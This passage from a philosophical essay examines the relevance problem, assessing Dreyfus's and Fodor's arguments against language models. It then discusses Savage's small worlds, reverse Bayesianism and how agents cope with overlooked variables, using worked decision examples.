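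People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and Millière and Buckner report a 2024 study by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues in which language models did the same. In work from 2025, researchers examined the internal workings of language models and found a possible reason. A model can form a general mechanism for judging whether an argument is valid, but what it has learned about the world, which has no bearing on validity, can override that mechanism.

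Millière and Buckner report that such failures persist, and that models which solve advanced problems in mathematics can still get variations on the kilogram riddle wrong. Developers have since added a stage of training that teaches a model to write out a "chain of thought" before it answers. Models trained this way consistently do better on reasoning tasks, so failure rates from 2023 probably overstate how often the newest models fail. However, in some studies the validity of the written reasoning had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right, so a model that writes "the mimosa is irrelevant" may not have chosen its route by ignoring the mimosa.

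### An alternative that Dreyfus left out

Dreyfus died in 2017, before chatbots of this kind were widely available. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, ask how his criticism of AI applies to them, and start from his treatment of chess. Dreyfus did not claim that computers could never play it well, though his opponents often said he had. He accepted that they could in principle, but doubted that anyone could manage it in practice, and Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasons as a process of elimination:

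- A computer could follow every possible line of play to the end. Claude Shannon had estimated that there are at least 10<sup>120</sup> possible games of chess, so this is out of the question.
- It could use a shortcut like the one for nim, a game in which players take matchsticks from rows. A short calculation always finds the winning move in nim if there is one, but nobody knows of anything similar for chess.
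- It could use rules of thumb to pick out a few promising moves and examine only those. Dreyfus thought that this would fail, because experts do not see promising moves by following rules and so cannot write the rules down for a programmer.

Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, also used a database of 700,000 games by grandmasters. If the position on the board had come up before, it checked which moves the players had made, how often, how strong the players were and how the games had ended. It then favoured the moves with the best record, and sometimes played one without further search. Martin and Williams call this database a "material sedimentation of human intelligence". The grandmasters' skill guided the computer even though nobody had turned that skill into rules. Martin and Williams see an affinity between this technique and the new language models.

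Learning relevance from text seems to be the best reply to Dreyfus. Even if he was right that people cannot state what makes something relevant, their writing gives evidence of it, because they mention what matters and leave out most of what doesn't. Someone whose lawn flooded after roadworks complains about the pipe, not the colour of the workmen's van. A network that learns to predict such complaints has to learn something about what belongs in them, without anyone having to write a rule.

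Deep Blue's record helped only when the same position came up again. Most conversations have no exact precedent, so language models have to deal with new cases. According to Millière and Buckner, they can memorise only a limited amount, and they demonstrably produce text that was not in their training data. Sophisticated sceptics accept that the networks handle cases similar to their training examples, but doubt that they reliably handle ones that are really different.

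The way a network processes text also weakens Dreyfus's regress of contexts. A token starts with the same numbers in every context, and each layer changes them a little while also changing the numbers for the surrounding tokens. The network therefore doesn't have to settle the context before interpreting the words. "Invitation", "colleague" and "Saturday" can each help determine what the others mean.

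### Which of Fodor's claims survive

Fodor doubted that a computation, which responds only to local form, could register that a windless day complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. A language model represents the sentence about the wind with different numbers depending on whether "sail" or "drive" came before it. Each multiplication is local in Fodor's sense, but the result depends on the whole passage. Ludwig and Schneider had already shown that local computations could depend on context in this way, and language models do it routinely.

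Fodor also held that an agent which consults everything will run out of time. This is false for a text of limited length, since a language model using attention can consult all the earlier text at each step and still finish in a practical amount of time. Fodor concluded that no kind of computation we knew how to build settles beliefs as people do, but we have since learned how to build other kinds.

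Fodor might still defend part of his view, because he thought that people both connect distant pieces of knowledge and judge how well a whole body of beliefs fits together, and language models seem much better at the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that reasoning by analogy is "isotropy in the purest form", since it carries information between areas that seemed unrelated. Millière and Buckner report that language models match people on several tests of analogy. These tests are easier than thinking of a new analogy, as Kekulé did when he connected a snake with the structure of benzene, because they usually supply both halves of the comparison. The results are still a difficulty for Fodor, since he chose analogy as his example of isotropy.

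The evidence on coherence is less favourable. Researchers trained a small network only on records of moves in the board game Othello. They found a map of the board in its internal numbers, and when they changed a square on that map, the network's next move changed to fit. Later work suggested that the network kept track of the board by adding up the results of many local rules of thumb, some of which conflicted, rather than by using a single consistent method. This is one small network and a board game, but the result agrees with what Wong and colleagues found when their language model let one surprising race outweigh all the others. Their remedy was to hand the relevant facts to a program made of explicit symbols, the sort of inner language Fodor believed in. If Wong and colleagues are right about people, much of our reasoning does take the form Fodor proposed, but he was wrong that computation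 cannot find what is relevant.

Miracchi rejected the whole approach in 2020, before the current language models existed. She argued that a computation depends only on the formal properties of its symbols, while an intelligent agent responds to what things mean, and meaning involves the agent's relations to the world. She concluded that formal processes could imitate an agent's behaviour only in specialised and restricted circumstances, which was her explanation for why the AI systems of the time were brittle. Chatbots can now discuss such a wide range of things sensibly that "restricted" is hard to defend. However, no test of relevance could refute her claim that such a program is not sensitive to meaning, because the claim may be true even of a program that always brings up the right facts.

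Another objection is that language models don't address the original problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that problem as how to capture relevance in sentence-like representations "of the sort used in classical AI". A language model stores its knowledge as billions of numbers instead, so it doesn't solve the problem as stated. It may give us a reason to stop trying to solve it, although the encyclopedia also notes arguments that the frame problem arises for neural networks too.

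I think the strongest objection is that a language model may reproduce our sense of relevance without explaining it. Chow said that the designers of search engines had already worked out what was relevant to what. Nobody did this for a language model, but it learned from text written by people who had already worked it out. This doesn't disqualify the model, since people also learn most of what they know about pipes from others. But it leaves open how the writers learned what was relevant. They can't all have learned it from text, and a child learns what matters from far fewer words than a language model does.

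Wong and colleagues propose, in general terms, that people, like their system, have learned large numbers of statistical associations, which bring relevant knowledge to mind. A match between a program's answers and people's is only indirect evidence for this hypothesis about human minds. Associations alone also can't explain how people find what is relevant, because the woman with the wet lawn has thousands that are irrelevant.

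Millière and Buckner also warn against dismissing language models too quickly. They call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that a network trained to predict the next token can do nothing except predict tokens. To find out what a network has learned, they recommend experiments that change its internal states. In one such experiment, researchers erased the information about whether a noun was singular or plural, and the network became worse at choosing the right verb, so it must have been using that information. To test relevance in a similar way, researchers could find whatever inside a network leads it from a wet lawn to the road outside, remove it, and see whether the network stops mentioning the burst pipe in its answers.

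## When a choice made in a partial model can be trusted

However an agent chooses what to model, its model leaves things out, so it needs some reason to believe that the missing parts would not have changed its choice. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this problem in his 1954 book, which set out what became the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. In that theory, a rational agent assigns a probability to every state of the world and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

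### Small worlds and the grand world

For Savage, a state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is deciding whether to add a sixth may need only two states: the sixth egg is good, or it is rotten. A small world is a list of states that ignores some distinctions. If someone cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state of their small world, but it covers 2,048 states of the whole dozen. The grand world ignores no distinctions, so it goes beyond the full model of earlier sections, which contains only what the agent knows.

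Savage contrasted two proverbs. An agent that follows "look before you leap" considers every state in advance and chooses a plan that covers them all. In the extreme case, it decides now how to live the rest of its life. Savage thought that nobody could plan even a picnic this way. An agent that follows "you can cross that bridge when you come to it" leaves most of the world aside and isolates a problem small enough for the first proverb to work. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that Savage's modern followers treat his theory as the rational way to make every choice, although Savage called it "preposterous" to apply it outside such a small world.

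Savage could not say how to pick a small world. He thought it took judgement and experience, and that there might be no sharp general principles for it. So an agent can use his theory to decide what to do once it has a list of relevant states, but the relevance problem is how to get that list.

### A party and the wind

Suppose a host is deciding whether to hold a party indoors or in the garden. An indoor party is worth 6. A garden party is worth 10 if the day is dry, which has a probability of 0.7, and 0 if it is wet. The garden party therefore has an expected utility of 7, so the host chooses the garden.

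The host has left out the wind, which strikes on 40 per cent of dry days and cuts the value of an outdoor party to 5:

| Weather | Probability | Value outdoors without wind in the model | Value outdoors with wind in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and calm | 0.42 | 10 | 10 |
| Dry and windy | 0.28 | 10 | 5 |
| Wet | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | 7 | 5.6 |

Indoors is now better, by 6 to 5.6. But the host could have made the same choice without a variable for wind. An outdoor party on a dry day is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 on average. If the host had valued "dry" at 8 instead of 10, the small model would also have given 0.7 × 8 = 5.6.

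A host can learn the average without ever thinking of wind. Someone who has given many garden parties on dry days, and remembers roughly how good they were, will estimate the average at about 8. Experience can therefore make a small model reliable even when the agent doesn't know what it has left out. The estimate stops being reliable if the host moves to a windier town.

Averaging can also hide the benefit of an option. Suppose a windbreak makes a windy day as good as a calm one but subtracts 0.5 from the party's value. An outdoor party with a windbreak is worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, more than either of the original choices. In the model that values "dry" at 8 and leaves out wind, the windbreak only lowers the party's value by 0.5.

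Many omissions are harmless. If wind struck on only 20 per cent of dry days, the garden would be worth 6.3, so the small model would still lead to the right choice despite giving the wrong value. The choice reverses only if wind strikes on more than about 29 per cent of dry days. The host's margin for error is the best option's lead over the next, here 1 point. When the lead is large, a model can leave out a lot without changing the choice.

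With the larger model, the host gains 0.4 by choosing an option worth 6 instead of one worth 5.6. The model is worth building if the time and effort come to less than that, but the host learns the exact gain only by building it. The host can estimate the gain beforehand, like the value of any other computation, only if they have thought of wind.

Delaying a decision can help more than improving the model. If the host can wait until the morning and hold the party outdoors only when it is dry, the party is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4 on average, even if the host ignores wind. Considering the wind that morning as well would add only 0.28.

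### Savage's condition and why it troubled him

Savage saw that what an agent treats as a definite outcome, such as being "outdoors and dry", is nearly always a gamble. In his example, Jones is choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. How much he would enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the money.

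A small world leads to the same choices as the grand world if the utility of each outcome equals its average utility in the grand world, as 8 did for the dry party, and each event has the same probability in both. The second requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because Savage defined an agent's probabilities by its choices between bets.

Suppose someone lets the host choose between getting an umbrella if it rains tomorrow and getting one if it doesn't. The umbrella is worth 4 on a wet day and 1 on a dry one, and the probability of rain is 0.3. The bet on rain is worth 1.2 and the bet against it 0.7, so the host bets on rain even though a dry day is more likely. In a small world where an umbrella has one fixed value, the values of the two bets imply a probability of rain of 1.2/1.9, or about 0.63. The host's choices are consistent with that small world, so nobody could tell from them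 that the probability is wrong.

Savage called a small world of this sort a pseudo-microcosm, and one with the right probabilities a microcosm. The condition that separates them is

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

for any two outcomes f and g and any event B in the small world that has some chance of happening. E stands for the expected value in the grand world, so the condition is that the average difference in value between two outcomes must be the same whichever event occurs. Umbrellas fail it when the event is rain. A cash prize in an ordinary lottery meets it, because the numbers on the winning ticket make no difference to what money is worth to the winner.

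Savage was troubled that checking the condition seems to require the grand world, because the agent has to know how the value of each outcome varies with everything the small world ignores. He believed that people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but he had no usable test and admitted that this was a reason for caution.

Economists have since looked for conditions that suit limited agents better. Quiggin (2008) considers an agent whose awareness grows over time, and derives conditions on its beliefs and preferences that separate what it is aware of from what it is not. If these conditions hold, the agent's small world is adequate and its choices stay consistent as it learns. The conditions presumably fail in the party example, since wind changes what a dry day is worth, but a host who has never thought of wind cannot notice this.

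### What to do about a variable nobody had considered

Suppose the host does think of wind. Standard probability theory offers little help here. A Bayesian agent holds probabilities and revises them by conditionalization. When it learns that A is true, its new probability for B is its old probability for B given A. This requires the agent to already have a probability for A. Thinking of wind for the first time changes the agent's list of possibilities, which is called awareness growth.

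Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two kinds of growth in awareness. In refinement, an agent splits an old possibility into finer ones, such as "dry" into "dry and calm" and "dry and windy". In expansion, the agent adds a new possibility to the old ones, as when the woman with the wet lawn adds a burst pipe to her list of causes.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for both. If P is the agent's probability function before the discovery and P<sup>+</sup> the one after it, then for any two of the old possibilities A and B that exclude each other,

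P(A)/P(B) = P<sup>+</sup>(A)/P<sup>+</sup>(B)

Suppose the woman gave the sprinkler a probability of 0.6, the neighbours' children 0.3 and dew 0.1. She then thinks of a burst pipe and gives it 0.5. Under reverse Bayesianism, the others shrink in proportion, to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the sprinkler is still twice as likely as the children. The rule gets its name because it reverses what a Bayesian agent does after ruling out a possibility, which is to divide that possibility's probability among the remaining ones in proportion to their own.

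Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. In their model, a state specifies which outcome each action would have, so two actions and two outcomes make four states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine, and discovering a third action instead raises it to eight. Their main assumption is that a discovery does not change the agent's preferences between bets that differ only on the old states. If the woman preferred a bet on the sprinkler to a bet on the children, she still does after thinking of the pipe.

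The rule leaves open how likely the new possibility is. If the pipe had a probability of 0.2, the sprinkler would have 0.48, and the rule would still be satisfied. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply an agent's starting probabilities either. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption that narrows the range of probabilities the new possibility can have. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended reverse Bayesianism to discoveries that also rule out something the agent had thought possible.

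In the party example, the rule holds, since the ratio of dry to wet stays at 7 to 3 when wind enters the model. The choice still reverses because the value of a dry day has changed. Karni and Vierø assume that an agent still ranks the old outcomes, and gambles on those outcomes, in the same order. That is reasonable if the outcomes already included everything that matters. The economist Franz Dietrich points out that Savage's theory ideally needs such outcomes, but that in real life an agent's concepts change.

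### Discoveries that shift the old odds

Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who had said she would be working late, go into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, a possibility you had never considered. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship. The ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has changed, which reverse Bayesianism rules out, yet you have not been irrational.

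Their example of refinement concerns a cinema. You know that tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. It then occurs to you that the language could be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose you first thought the two genres equally likely. You now give easy language a probability of 0.8, and a thriller a probability of 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.4 if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64.

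A defender can say that you already knew about the owner and so should have expected a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you were missing a link in the inference until you thought of language as something that could be easy or difficult. Another defence divides the event into two steps. You first become aware of the new possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then learn something from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step hard to justify, because nothing happens between the two steps for you to learn from.

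They also reject a fallback rule, which requires the old probabilities to stay the same only on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover every case, so this rule would forbid any change to their probabilities, and the cinema example is a counterexample to it too.

The rule also does not determine which descriptions to carry over. Suppose the woman had considered only dew and the sprinkler, and thought them equally likely. Of the two, only the sprinkler used mains water, so she also thought dew and mains water equally likely. Now she thinks of a burst pipe, which would also involve mains water. If she keeps both the ratio of dew to sprinkler and the ratio of dew to mains water, then the sprinkler must be exactly as likely as mains water, and the pipe gets no probability at all. She therefore has to drop one of the ratios.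 The law of inertia has the same problem with "green" and "grue".

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) replies to Anna Mahtani's 2021 counterexamples by separating two stages. The agent first revises its list of possibilities, then extends its probabilities to the new list. According to Roussos, we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second. This seems right for the woman's case, where the difficulty is working out what "mains water" now covers.

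Steele and Stefánsson themselves keep a limited role for the rule, suggesting that it holds when the discovery is not evidence for one old possibility over another. That makes the rule a default, much like the law of inertia. An agent therefore has to judge what its discovery is relevant to before it can apply the rule.

An agent might prepare for discoveries by reserving some probability for "something else". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make good sense of a possibility whose content it cannot specify, though they mention a proposal by Simon Grant and John Quiggin to base its probability on how often the agent has been surprised in the past. To decide, the agent also needs to know how good or bad "something else" would be. A host who remembers that something unforeseen completely ruined one dry garden party in five could value a dry day at 0.8 × 10 = 8, and would choose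 correctly without knowing what might ruin the party.

### Signs that something is missing

All this applies only once the agent has thought of the new variable. Before that, it can at best notice that its model is doing badly. In a 1984 talk, published in Slovak as *Cesta k inteligencii* (2024), Dennett explained why an intelligent agent has to oversimplify and then monitor itself. He compares small omissions to the rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic, which are harmless one by one but can add up. For example, we can't see a plant grow from one moment to the next, so at each moment we expect no change, yet after some weeks the plant is taller. A clever agent would notice how often it has to correct its record and suppose that some changes are too small to see, while a dull one would just make the correction and carry on.

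The clearest sign that a model is wrong is a surprising outcome, such as a party worth 5 on a day when the host's model allowed only 10. But most models allow for bad luck, so a single surprise proves little. A run of poor predictions is better evidence. Suppose the host expects one dry garden party in twenty to disappoint, and three of the next five do. If the model were right, a run of five would include at least three disappointments only about once in 860 times. If wind spoiled 40 per cent of dry days, it would happen about a third of the time.

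Instead of adding a variable, the host could lower the value of a dry day to 8. The average would then be correct, but every party would still be either 2 better or 3 worse than predicted, and no other single value would fit both kinds of day. An error that remains at every setting of the existing variables suggests that a variable is missing. Karni and Vierø mention the case of light, which in Newton's mechanics should travel faster from a moving torch than from one at rest, by the speed of the torch. It travels at the same speed however fast the torch moves, so physicists could not remove the error by measuring the torch more carefully.

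None of these signs identifies what is missing. The disappointing parties could be due to wind, wasps or the neighbours' music, and the host has to think of these before checking which was present on the bad days. An agent can still benefit from noticing that it is making no progress. Dennett had a dog that liked to fetch tennis balls but couldn't hold two at once. When there were two on the lawn, it would drop one to grab the other, then drop that one to go back for the first. After twenty or thirty exchanges it gave up. It need not have understood what was wrong, because a crude sensitivity to its own repetition was enough to free it to do something else.

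### Failures that look like success

An agent sees the outcome of only the option it takes. It will be disappointed when it takes an option that its model made look too good, but it may never find out that its model made an option look too bad, because it will avoid that option.

Suppose the garden has a covered terrace that the host has never thought of as shelter. When it rains, guests would move under it, and the party would be worth 5 instead of 0. An outdoor party is then worth 5.6 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1 on average. A host who knows about the wind but overlooks the terrace calculates 5.6 and stays indoors. Each party is worth 6, as the model predicted, but that is 1.1 less than it would be worth outdoors on average.

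A host who overlooked both the wind and the terrace would have valued the garden at 7 and correctly gone outdoors, because the two omissions almost cancel. Adding only the wind makes the model more accurate about dry days but makes the decision worse. So an agent can't assume that each true variable it adds makes its choices more trustworthy, and it can't judge those choices by how accurate its predictions are. The host who values "dry" at 8 mispredicts every dry garden party but would still choose correctly if there were no terrace, while the host who stays indoors predicts every party perfectly and chooses wrongly.

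People who ignored the notches in Ho and colleagues' mazes were in a similar position, since the longer route still led to the goal. Alternative neglect may persist partly because people often blame bad luck when a prediction is somewhat too low. An agent can also miss a danger until it causes a disaster, as Dennett's first robot got no warning before the explosion. This is likely when the danger is rare. If an omitted variable causes a disaster once in a thousand occasions, an agent has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a hundred of them without any sign of it.

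The host could find the terrace by sometimes trying the option that looks worse. By the host's own figures, holding one party in the garden is worse by only 0.4 on average, though the host would learn something only if it rained. But an experiment helps only if the agent looks at the right result. Karni and Vierø describe how French doctors in Panama, during the first attempt to build the canal, stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants from crawling up. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever, but nobody yet knew that mosquitoes carried it. Removing the bowls from one ward might have reduced the fever there, but a doctor testing a defence against ants would have counted ants rather than fever cases.
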